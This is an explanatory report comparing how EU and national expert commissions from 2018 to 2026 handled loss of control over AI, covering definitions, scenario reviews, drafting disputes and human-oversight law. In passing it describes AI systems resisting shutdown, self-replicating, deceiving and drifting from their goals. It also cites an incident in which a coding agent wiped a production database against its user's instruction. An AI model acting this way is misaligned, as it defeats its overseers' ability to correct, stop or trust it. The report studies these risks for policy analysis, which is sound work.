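# How national expert commissions frame loss of control over AI, 2018 to 2026

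## What expert commissions do, and what they mean by loss of control

Since 2018, governments in Europe, North America and Asia have appointed experts to advise them on artificial intelligence (AI), and have based national strategies partly on that advice. One concern that reached these experts is loss of control, meaning that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Some official documents omit it, others give it a sentence, and since 2025 a few legal texts have required AI developers to assess it. Comparing these documents takes some care because they come from bodies with different powers and use the word "control" in different senses.

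### How a commission works

An expert commission is a group of outside experts that a government or legislature appoints to advise it. A written mandate sets what the group may examine, for whom, and whether it may recommend policy. *Experts in governance* (Christensen, Hesstvedt and colleagues, 2025) describes such commissions as a key route by which expert knowledge enters policy making in the Nordic countries.

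The European Union has unusually detailed rules for its equivalent, the expert groups that advise the European Commission (the EU's executive, not an expert commission in the sense used here). The *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016) requires a department that wants a group to define the group's mandate clearly and state what type of advice it needs. The department normally recruits through a public call, open for at least four weeks, and aims for a balance of expertise, geography and interests. Some members sit as individuals and must act independently. Others represent an interest that several stakeholders share, or sit for companies, charities, universities or national authorities. Applicants for the independent seats must declare their interests, but officials may still admit someone with a conflict by barring them from drafting recommendations or by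 appointing them as an interest representative instead.

Governments can steer the advice at this early stage. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, interviewed 26 civil servants and academics and analysed more than 400 Norwegian commissions active between 1990 and 2017. Politicians narrowed the terms of reference and chose some members on partisan grounds, but very rarely interfered once the work had begun. Civil servants also shaped the commissions' design and then took part in their work, as members or through the secretariat. Both groups exercised the most control over commissions under the finance ministry. Parties can also bargain over a mandate. In 2025 a Norwegian party agreed to support the government's budget only after it had won promises of changes to one commission's mandate (Forum and Hesstvedt, 2026).

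This evidence comes from one country and does not establish how any particular government treated its AI advisers. It does mean that a commission's silence on loss of control is weak evidence of what its members thought, because the mandate or the choice of members may have kept the subject out.

Advisory committees in Norway, Germany and the EU propose policy by consensus. A University of Oslo (2023) summary of research by Cathrine Holst and a co-author describes the result as a "coordinated negotiated expertise". Consensus favours wording that members can accept for different reasons. For example, those who think loss of control is urgent and those who think it is fanciful can both accept a sentence that calls for more research.

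A commission delivers its report to the ministry or legislature that asked for it, and has no power to carry out its own proposals. In Norway, the ministry usually sends the report out for public consultation before it drafts a bill. Other governments publish a point-by-point response, include some of the recommendations in a strategy, or do nothing. Hesstvedt and Christensen review earlier research on commissions, including cases where governments ignored them because their recommendations were politically unwelcome.

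### Documents that resemble a commission's report

A parliamentary committee consists of legislators, who take evidence from experts but reach their own conclusions. In Britain, the government by convention replies to a House of Commons committee within about two months. A ministry buys a contractor's report from a company or research institute. The writers are bound by a contract, and the ministry need not agree with what they write. A national strategy is the government's own statement of its AI aims and planned actions, so the government can use it to assign a task to a ministry and fund that task, which advisers cannot do.

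A scientific panel also consists of outside experts, but its job is to assess evidence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 from the Secretary-General's recommended list, according to the United Nations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel works by loose consensus, so its text represents broad agreement, but no member has to endorse every point. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, to which 100 AI experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise makes no policy recommendations. Such bodies refrain from proposing laws because of their mandates, so one cannot infer that their members think a law is unnecessary.

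### Alignment, oversight and four meanings of control

A system is controllable if people can direct, correct or stop it, and aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a system that robustly pursues its developers' goals will remain controllable, but a misaligned system may also remain under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. A government can therefore ask for shutdown procedures and limits on access without waiting for researchers to solve alignment.

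Controllability also comes in degrees. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that starts with a machine that follows orders exactly. Such a machine is dangerous because it takes careless instructions literally. It also cannot obey the order "disobey me." A machine that applies common sense, or works out what the person probably wants, avoids some of that danger but is harder for its developers to predict. The scheme ends with a machine that acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command. Yampolskiy counts full delegation of this kind as a loss of control.

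Human oversight is the requirement that a person can supervise and override an AI system's decisions. It concerns people and procedures, and it can exist on paper without much effect. The UN panel found that having a person check an AI system's work, whether once at the end or after each step, does not necessarily improve results, and that nobody has yet made oversight measurable. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths; existential risk is the extreme case of human extinction or permanent collapse. Loss of control is one possible route to catastrophe. Deliberate misuse of AI by people is another, and a document may discuss misuse at length while barely mentioning loss of control.

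"Control" has at least four meanings in official texts, and the UN panel's preliminary report uses all of them. The first is that a person can override a single decision, as when a benefits officer reverses an automated refusal. The panel's remarks on human reviewers use this meaning. The second is that a system performs in use as it did in tests. Checking this is what the panel calls verification, which it considers an open challenge. The third is that a state governs the technology. The panel warns that countries that depend on foreign models can end up using AI without "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". The fourth is that humans can stop a capable autonomous system, and the panel writes that reliable methods for this "are lacking". Only the fourth meaning corresponds to loss of control as defined above and in a later brief by the panel, which the United Nations'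 *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises.

Different meanings of control call for different remedies. An appeals procedure helps someone whose benefit claim a machine refused, but it does not stop a system from copying itself to another server. A national computing centre may reduce dependence on foreign firms and still run models that its engineers cannot reliably stop. A commission can therefore recommend "human control" throughout its report without addressing loss of control.

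*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) objects that even specialists write about losing control without first explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires that a person or group can choose and revise goals, has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, has enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and has subordinate systems whose goals fit the main one. The definition separates two things that official texts often treat as one: losing control of a machine, and losing the ability to get what people need, such as a reliable food supply. But it is too broad to be much help in sorting recent warnings about AI, because it implies, as Chin and colleagues accept, that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time.

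### Apollo Research's review of 130 works

In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner calls loss of control "poorly defined to date". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, had already tried to assess how poorly the term was defined. Its findings appear in a long report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) and are summarised in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

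The definitions they collected conflict. Some apply only to machines more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some refer to losing control and others to losing oversight, and they differ on whether people could ever regain it. The Gladstone Action Plan, a contractor's report for the US State Department, describes a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". A 2025 US Senate bill uses a much broader definition, which includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Usage in other industries offered little help, since the phrase can refer to unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity and to a mislaid radioactive source in nuclear regulation.

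Stix and colleagues then compared two definitions that had come out of wide consultation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers on complying with the EU AI Act, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code also lists possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals; *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the list in full. The *International AI Safety Report* has a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The two definitions differ on an incident in which a coding system wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. Read literally, the EU wording covers this case because the user could not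 reliably direct the system, while the report's definition excludes it because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with significant effects on the EU market.

Because definitions had not settled the matter, they turned to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept the passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others concern war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation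 of people.

Stix and colleagues contrasted the 12 on two dimensions. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. On that basis they propose three degrees:

- **Deviation:** harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion that they adapted from a US government risk assessment.
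- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as extinction.

Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded loss of control, four are strict, and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover everyday failures of AI systems.

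The three degrees are useful vocabulary, but the measurement behind them is weak. Stix and colleagues used a single estimate of economic cost per scenario as a stand-in for both dimensions, so their graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or minor but hard to stop. The scale is logarithmic and runs from $1 to about $550 trillion, which puts the $1.4 billion threshold at 62 out of 100. The graph may lack small events only because authors choose not to write scenarios about them. Stix and colleagues call the graph experimental and the boundaries inexact, and add that loss of control may happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred.

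### A scale for how far a concern gets

The five-step scale below records what anyone did about the concern, whichever definition an official document adopts. The scale was created for this report, and no government or commission uses it. The example sentences are invented, and all deal with the same risk, an AI system that its operators cannot shut down.

| Step | Invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Mentioned | "Some experts fear that future AI systems may resist shutdown." |
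| Assessed | "In 6 of the 40 trials we examined, the system interfered with a shutdown order, and we expect this to become more common." |
| Recommended | "The government should require developers to prove that operators can shut down their systems." |
| Assigned to a named actor | "The Ministry of Digital Affairs will publish a shutdown test by June and report the results to parliament." |
| Made binding | "No developer may release an AI system that has failed the shutdown test; the regulator may fine any developer that does." |

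The fourth step requires someone with authority over the actor. If a commission proposes that the ministry write the test, the concern stays at "recommended" until the government accepts the task. A concern is rhetorical when a document mentions it without tying any action to it, as in the first sentence.

A count of mentions would give each row of the table one point. It would also rank a statute that deals with shutdown failures in one clause below a report that describes them on thirty pages but proposes nothing. It would treat warnings and dismissals alike, since a writer who calls loss of control a distraction has still mentioned it. A search for "control" picks up all four meanings, while a search for "loss of control" misses much of the relevant writing, because most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never use the term.

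The scale measures the form of a commitment, not its effect. A law that obliges developers to "give due consideration" to loss of control reaches the top step, but may change nothing if no regulator checks compliance. A recommendation sits lower, yet it may change a good deal if it leads a government to pay for a laboratory and forty researchers. When form and effect differ, the money, staff and powers involved deserve more weight than the step. Commitments also do not always move up the steps in order. Legislators sometimes write a duty that no commission proposed, and governments repeal duties. When a recommendation and a law agree, the commission may have persuaded the government, or both may have responded to the same event.

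## The EU expert group, 2018–2019: long-term risk moves to a footnote

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to advise it on AI. Within ten months the group had published a draft and a final version of its ethics guidelines. In the draft, the members explained how a future AI system might stop sharing human values and called for resources to study such risks, but they left both the explanation and the call out of the final version.

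### Mandate and members

The Commission invited applications to the expert group between 9 March and 9 April 2018. According to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the mandate covered ethical principles for AI and "mid- and long-term policy recommendations", which would feed into EU legislation and a new digital strategy. Unlike the scientific panels described above, this group could therefore recommend policy, including for the longer term.

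One working group drafted the ethics guidelines and another the policy recommendations. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented Europe's universities in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. The German journalists Klöver and Fanta put industry's share higher in *No red lines*, an article published in English translation by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making. They counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, because they included people from trade associations. By their count, the software company SAP had three links to the group: an employee, the lobby association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

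### Section 5.5 of the draft

AI HLEG released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public consultation on 18 December 2018. The draft was not binding and did not represent the Commission's position. Its first chapter ends with five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that hide what they are, the scoring of citizens by public authorities, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns". The members noted that they had not agreed on how worrying any of these were. In a second warning, they described section 5.5, on the longer-term concerns, as "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

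The argument in section 5.5 is that all current AI works in a single domain and needs trained engineers to specify its targets, but that more serious possibilities, which are by nature speculative, come into view over a longer horizon. Their probability may be very low, but the harm could in some cases be very high, so a risk assessment should keep them in view. Someone should also invest resources in "minimizing epistemic indeterminacy about long-term risks", that is, in finding out more about them.

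The members gave three examples. The first was artificial consciousness, meaning systems that have subjective experience and might suffer. The second was artificial moral agents, which would make moral judgements on their own and act on them. The members thought such agents could make it harder to keep humans responsible. The third example, and the closest to loss of control, was AGI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision.

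Footnote 20 explains that such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another. Even if the original designers had carefully given it human values, nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same or remained aligned through such a complex process. The members added that this did not apply to existing AI or to systems that merely learn from experience. They wanted researchers in the area to observe safety conditions and what they called the ethics of risk.

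The footnote describes a loss of alignment but does not address whether people could still switch the system off. It includes no experiment, estimate or date. It does give a mechanism that readers can examine and dispute, which a sentence about "some experts" fearing powerful machines would not.

### Seven weeks of revision

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019. On its page for the final text, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission reported more than 500 comments on the draft. The group had little time to consider them. According to Metzinger's slides, it planned to agree the first two chapters in principle on 14 February and the third on 25 February, finish the text on 18 and 19 March, and deliver it on 20 March.

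Some respondents wanted a more positive document. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, warned that a negative tone could put students off careers in the field and that the guidelines should not "encourage alarmists to delay progress". That passage criticised the draft's general tone and did not single out section 5.5. In the summary of its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge discussed methods, such as learning from the cybersecurity community and exploring different degrees of openness in research, rather than defending the section.

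The trade press did not treat long-term risk as a leading issue either. Shortly before publication, Petitjean reported in *"Prudent" guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* that the most controversial issues in the draft had been how far AI decisions can be explained, the possibility of opting out, lethal weapons and scoring systems. The dispute over section 5.5 seems to have taken place mainly inside the group.

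### What remained in April 2019

The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. It kept a paragraph on potential longer-term concerns but moved it from the chapter on rights and principles to a list of examples near the end.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | In the main text, as one of three examples | In footnote 76, alongside superintelligence |
| How alignment might fail | Footnote 20: through repeated self-improvement | No explanation |
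| Likelihood | Possibly very low, with potentially very high harm | Uncertain; the footnote adds that many consider the examples unrealistic |
| Action | Invest resources in reducing uncertainty | "Regular assessments" |
| Who should act | No one in particular | No one in particular |

On the five-step scale, the draft just reaches "recommended". The expert group's members asked for resources without saying how much or from whom, and did so in a section on which they openly disagreed. The final paragraph formally ranks the same, because it also calls for action.

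AGI is harder to place, but "mentioned" is the fairer label. The final paragraph recommends assessing long-term concerns, and footnote 76 gives AGI as a possible example while noting that many people reject it. An official who agrees with them could carry out every recommended assessment without considering AGI. The danger described in footnote 20 is no longer on the scale because the final text omits it.

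The call for "regular assessments" set no interval and came with no budget. The expert group worked only until 2020, so it could not have carried them out for long, and no ministry, agency or research centre was responsible for doing so.

### Who removed it

Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members, describe two deletions. One concerned "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define some. After several workshops, they proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to the article, industry representatives then pushed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Ursula Pachl, who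 represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, attributed the removal chiefly to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The other deletion concerned long-term risk. The article reports that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in the document. It includes no reply from either, so the account rests on what other members told the journalists. If this account is right, the pressure on section 5.5 came at least partly from academics, and industry influence does not fully explain the deletion. Metzinger has since blamed both groups, writing in *Applied ethics* (2025) that in 2019 "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" still dismissed artificial consciousness.

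Klöver and Fanta also write, incorrectly, that the section on long-term risks "disappeared completely". A paragraph on the subject survived in the main text, with its call for regular assessments, and their article later quotes the footnote, in a translation that differs from the published wording. The explanation of how alignment could fail and the request for resources did disappear.

The footnote is typical of advice written by consensus, since it gives each side its own sentence. The Commission learned from it that its advisers disagreed, but not why.

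### The case against the final text, and for it

In an opinion piece published within days of the guidelines and excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also called them the best in the world, and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, agreed with both judgements. He had worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines towards the end of the drafting, but none reached the final version. Both men were therefore criticising the removal of ideas they had argued for.

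Metzinger's wider charge was "ethics washing", which his slides define as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He wanted binding, enforceable rules that had passed through a full democratic process. In the Forschung & Lehre interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he said that industry representatives above all had stifled more serious ethical approaches, and that large companies threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. He granted that they had one good argument, that strict standards might drive research to countries with lower ones. Molavi (2019), writing in a law journal, shared his concern about enforcement, arguing that the guidelines needed effective red lines and were weak on putting principles into practice. The charge of ethics washing looks weaker in hindsight, since the EU passed a binding law in 2024, though the debate may have delayed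 that law. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late.

Critics of the shorter text had conceded points that help to defend it. Section 5.5 described the risks as speculative and placed them in what seemed "the very distant future", and Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely. Floridi had made the sceptical case in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon. He accepted that a truly intelligent machine is logically possible but thought it utterly implausible, and he saw the fear of one as a distraction from real problems. The essay predates the group, so it is evidence of his views but not of what he said in the group's meetings.

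The purpose of the guidelines also provides a practical argument for leaving AGI out. In May 2019 Floridi, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, answered critics who found the text weak or unoriginal. He wrote that more than 70 sets of AI principles already existed, that companies could pick whichever suited what they were already doing, and that the guidelines would give Europe a single benchmark for trustworthy AI. His article does not mention AGI. But a benchmark has to apply to products that someone can examine, and in 2019 no company could have checked its software against footnote 20.

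Floridi's article also contains an argument for the other side. He rejected "innovate first, fix later", and cited climate change and the damage social media had done to democracy as reasons to plan innovation more carefully. In both cases, waiting for clear evidence of harm let the harm grow. The same reasoning supports a modest research budget for a risk that is unlikely but severe, and section 5.5 had asked for little more than that. The practical argument justifies keeping AGI out of a checklist for companies, but not dropping the request for resources, which had nothing to do with companies' compliance.

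### The recommendations of June 2019

The group's other report was a better place for such a request, because it was written for people who control budgets. According to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI*, the group published its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* on 26 June 2019, addressed them to policymakers and called for 33 actions. The European Commission says the recommendations are meant to guide trustworthy AI towards sustainability, growth, competitiveness and inclusion, but does not list long-term risk among these aims.

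Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported that the group favoured risk-based governance and a comprehensive mapping of the EU laws that already applied to AI. Risk-based governance, which sets stricter rules for systems that could do more damage, became the organising idea of the EU's AI Act. In the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, risk depended mainly on what a system was used for, such as hiring staff or grading exams. That approach suits a system with one job but is hard to apply to the kind described in section 5.5, whose danger would come from its general abilities rather than any particular use.

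### Human oversight reaches the statute book

One of the draft's ideas about control later became law. The fourth of its ten requirements was "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". The members wrote that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance. They also wrote that people should be able to step in earlier or more often when a system has a large effect on society, and that an employee who uses AI should be free to depart from its recommendation. Under the same requirement, systems must continue to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", that is, when people correct them less often, which is closer to the concerns of section 5.5.

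In the final version, the group cut the ten requirements to seven and listed "human agency and oversight" first. It described three forms of oversight: a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or decide whether and when to use it. In its checklist, the group asked companies whether they had provided a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. These items gave companies specific steps to take. The group began piloting the checklist in June 2019.

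The Commission took up the idea quickly. On the day the guidelines appeared, it supported their seven requirements in its own policy paper on trust in AI, the subject of Gasparotti and Hoffmann's briefing *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019). The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 then proposed making human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk uses. Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, still argued in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Human oversight was an exception, becoming Article 14 of the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and keeping that number in the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

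Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers and users who break these duties can be fined. On the five-step scale, human oversight moved from "recommended" in 2019 to "made binding" in 2024.

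The Act's preamble cites the expert group's guidelines and lists their seven requirements, which is good evidence that the group influenced it. But the group was not the only influence. EU data protection law had already given people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, and the group built on that law. Human oversight was also easy to agree on, because people could want a person to be able to overturn a refused loan without accepting any forecast about AGI.

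Most of Article 14 therefore concerns the first of the four meanings of control set out earlier, a person's power to override a single decision. The stop button comes closer to the fourth, the power to stop a capable autonomous system, but the article is written on the assumption that a well-designed button will work. A system whose goals had drifted, the concern raised in footnote 20, might resist being switched off, and Article 14 contains no test for this. The article also covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The most capable general-purpose models come under separate provisions, which legislators added after 2021.

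## France, Germany and the Netherlands, 2018–2021: control as human oversight of decisions

While the EU expert group was writing its guidelines, national governments were also collecting advice. Four bodies in France, Germany and the Netherlands published long reports on AI between March 2018 and November 2021. All four wanted people to stay in control of AI, by which they mostly meant control over particular decisions, such as whether to refuse a loan or release a prisoner. They discussed machines that might surpass people mainly to explain why they would concentrate on something else.

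Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, led a six-month mission for the prime minister with a small team, mostly from the French Digital Council, an advisory body. Germany's federal government appointed the Data Ethics Commission, a group of experts. An Enquete Commission is a temporary inquiry by the Bundestag, the German parliament, with equal numbers of legislators and outside experts. The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) is a permanent council that advises the Dutch government on long-term questions.

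### Villani and the "everyday" algorithms

In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) touched on superhuman machines in the introduction and in Part 5, on ethics. In the introduction, he listed the "myth of Singularity", the idea that self-improving machines will soon surpass human understanding, among the stories that new AI applications were reinforcing. He objected on political grounds, writing that prominent figures in the AI industry promoted such ideas and that California's way of thinking encouraged Europeans to believe that technology could develop in only one direction. He feared that France would come to depend on systems that other countries controlled.

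In Part 5 of his 2018 report for the French government, Cédric Villani set aside "purely speculative considerations" about existential threats to humanity and turned to the "everyday" algorithms that influence people's access to news, jobs and credit. He attached no recommendation to the remark.

Part 5 also has a section called "How Do We Stay in Control?", which deals with predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Its main example is COMPAS, American software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Judges may reject the software's score, but Villani explained that many would not, because they have to defend a decision to free a prisoner against the score but not a decision to follow it. Oversight can therefore fail even when a person has full legal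 power to overrule the machine. Villani wanted a procedure set in advance for assigning responsibility to a person, and he asked whether some judgements should never be left to machines.

He came closest to discussing loss of control when he wrote about weapons. He suggested that France could explore technical options, such as a way for a weapon to destroy itself or abandon its mission. He added that many experts thought a weapon as adaptable as a human being was very unlikely and a long way off, although this seemed to be what worried the public most.

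Villani's main proposals on ethics dealt with discrimination and opacity. He wanted a body of experts to audit algorithms, for example by sending a recruitment website large numbers of invented CVs from men and women with the same careers and comparing the interviews and salaries they were offered. Developers would have to assess whether their systems might discriminate. A national ethics committee would advise the state and lead public debate, including on "long-term perspectives". Villani argued that audits were necessary because nobody could guarantee in advance how a machine learning system would perform. Researchers who worried about loss of control started from the same uncertainty, but he was concerned with its consequences for fairness and the law.

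### The Data Ethics Commission's five levels

The German government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018 and gave it a year. Its mandate, as quoted in the International Institute of Communications' *Germany Opinion of the Data Ethics Commission* (2020), was to "develop ethical benchmarks and guidelines as well as specific recommendations for action" that would protect individuals, preserve social cohesion and promote prosperity. This wording allowed the members to discuss loss of control but did not prompt them to.

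The Data Ethics Commission (2019) devoted much of its opinion to algorithmic systems and treated AI as one type among them. Its main proposal was to regulate each application according to its "criticality", meaning how much harm it could do. The BfDI, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, summarised the principle as more conditions and more means of control as the potential for damage rises. The commission drew this as a pyramid with five levels:

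1. Applications with little or no potential for harm need no special rules.
2. Where there is some potential for harm, operators have duties such as publishing a risk assessment, and regulators can check the system after its release.
3. Where the potential is regular or significant, a regulator may also have to approve the system before anyone uses it.
4. Where the potential is serious, a regulator may also monitor the system continuously through a live connection.
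5. Where the potential is unacceptable, the law should ban the application wholly or partly.

Credit scoring shows how the levels work. A shop might use a simple score to decide whether customers may pay by invoice. A mistake is annoying, but the customer can pay by card or shop elsewhere, so level 2 seems enough. If almost every bank and landlord in the country relies on one company's score, a mistake can leave someone without a home and with nowhere else to apply. The same kind of software would then belong at level 4, where a regulator could monitor it while it runs.

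The commission also looked at how much of a decision a machine makes. Slides by IRDT (2021), a law and technology institute at the University of Trier, on the commission's position list three categories. In an "algorithm-based" decision, a person decides with the help of computed information. In an "algorithm-driven" decision, the output leaves the person little real choice. In an "algorithm-determined" decision, the machine decides alone. The middle category covers Villani's judge, who is formally free to disagree but has good reasons not to.

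The commission thought most algorithmic systems needed no new regulation. For the rest, the levels let legislators match the regulatory burden to the danger, which a general call for human control does not do. But the levels rank applications by the foreseeable harm from a known use, regardless of whether a system might resist correction by its operators. General-purpose models also fit the levels badly, as they did the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

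### The Enquete Commission sets strong AI aside

The Bundestag's much larger inquiry had 19 legislators and 19 experts, who met 94 times, in plenary and in project groups, and published about 800 pages in October 2020. They discussed strong AI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, in an early chapter on terminology. Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democratic legislator, both commission members, reproduce the passage in a selection for trade union readers. The commission wrote that no existing system came close to human abilities and that scientists disagreed about how close one could come. It considered such a development "very unlikely" (*sehr unwahrscheinlich*) in the short or medium term, so it concentrated on weak AI, which performs particular tasks and was already in use or realistic within a few years.

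The commission's forecast was about human-level machines, and it was a reasonable way to limit an inquiry that already covered health, transport and the media. But it did not address whether people could reliably stop less capable systems. Loss of control does not depend on human-level ability, since a system that writes and runs computer code might evade its operators without matching people at other tasks.

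The German commission examined the oversight of decisions in more detail than Villani had. German constitutional law requires that courts be able to review what the state does, and they can review a discretionary decision only if they know the reasons for it. The commission concluded that a learning system which cannot reveal its reasons may not make such decisions. Advice from a system to an official was harder to classify. If officials in practice nearly always follow the advice, the advice itself starts to burden the citizen and may need a basis in statute. The commission asked for research on whether officials do so, which meant treating human oversight as something to measure. Six years later, the UN's scientific panel noted that nobody had yet managed to measure it.

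According to the Bundestag's official summary (2020), the commission also wanted humans to keep making personnel decisions and the state to check its AI-supported decisions regularly for discrimination. It called on the government to work towards a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It saw no urgent need for new liability rules.

Schröder, the trade unionist, rated how far the report met his union's demands. He marked the demand that AI be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times green, for agreement. The report excluded strong AI from its scope, so "controllable" could only refer to the kinds of system that companies and public offices were already buying.

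The members attached 71 dissenting opinions and six replies. The official summary notes three dissents from its chapters, none of them about strong AI. The Christian Democrats dissented on data and on "people and society", which includes a digital tax on platforms. The Left Party dissented on business and work. The commission also argued over the Data Ethics Commission's levels. Sorting systems into risk classes in advance was "controversial", and the final recommendations relied mainly on each sector's existing regulators, with special requirements only for high-risk uses.

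### The Dutch council and "demystification"

The Dutch council (WRR) published its report in November 2021, and an English book edition, *Mission AI. The New System Technology*, followed in 2023. The council compared AI to the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. It called these "system technologies" because each changed society as a whole, in ways nobody could foresee at the start. It concluded that governments should prepare for a long process of fitting AI into society rather than respond to one incident at a time.

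The council divided this work into five tasks: demystification, contextualisation, engagement, regulation and positioning. Demystification means explaining what AI is and what it can do, so that the agenda isn't based on exaggerated hopes or fears. People who believe that an algorithm is neutral and all-knowing will trust it too much, while those who expect robots to take over may reject a useful tool or overlook its ordinary faults. This approach treats fear of superintelligence as a misconception to correct before the practical discussion starts. The council advised the government to learn about AI by working with it and to create public registers of the algorithms that authorities use, but it did not recommend research on controllability.

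The idea also had support in Germany. *Towards European Anticipatory Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from the foreign policy think tank DGAP, urged Europeans to drop a narrative that "mystifies AI as the major disruption yet to come", arguing that people develop and use technology, so it does not dictate their choices.

That argument is a good answer to fatalism, but people also build things they fail to control. The comparison with electricity is limited too. A power station can explode, but it does not look for ways around its safety valve, as people worry capable AI might. The WRR itself expected AI to change society in "fundamental and unpredictable ways", which is hard to reconcile with confidence about which futures are myths.

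### What governments took up

France acted on funding first. In 2018 the European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox* reported that the country planned to invest €1.5 billion in AI by 2022. In December 2019 a pilot committee on digital ethics started work under France's existing bioethics committee. It was a more modest version of the separate body Villani had wanted.

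The Data Ethics Commission mainly influenced EU policy. The European Commission's White Paper of February 2020 cited the German commission's five levels, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts uses of AI similarly, from unregulated to prohibited. The EU expert group had also favoured regulation by risk, so the German levels were one influence among several.

The Enquete Commission's effect is harder to trace. In April 2020, before the commission had finished, members of parliament pressed the government to adopt its recommendations promptly (Bundestag, 2020). The government updated its national AI strategy that December and raised planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion by 2025. But the extra money came from a stimulus package that the governing parties had agreed in June, four months before the commission reported.

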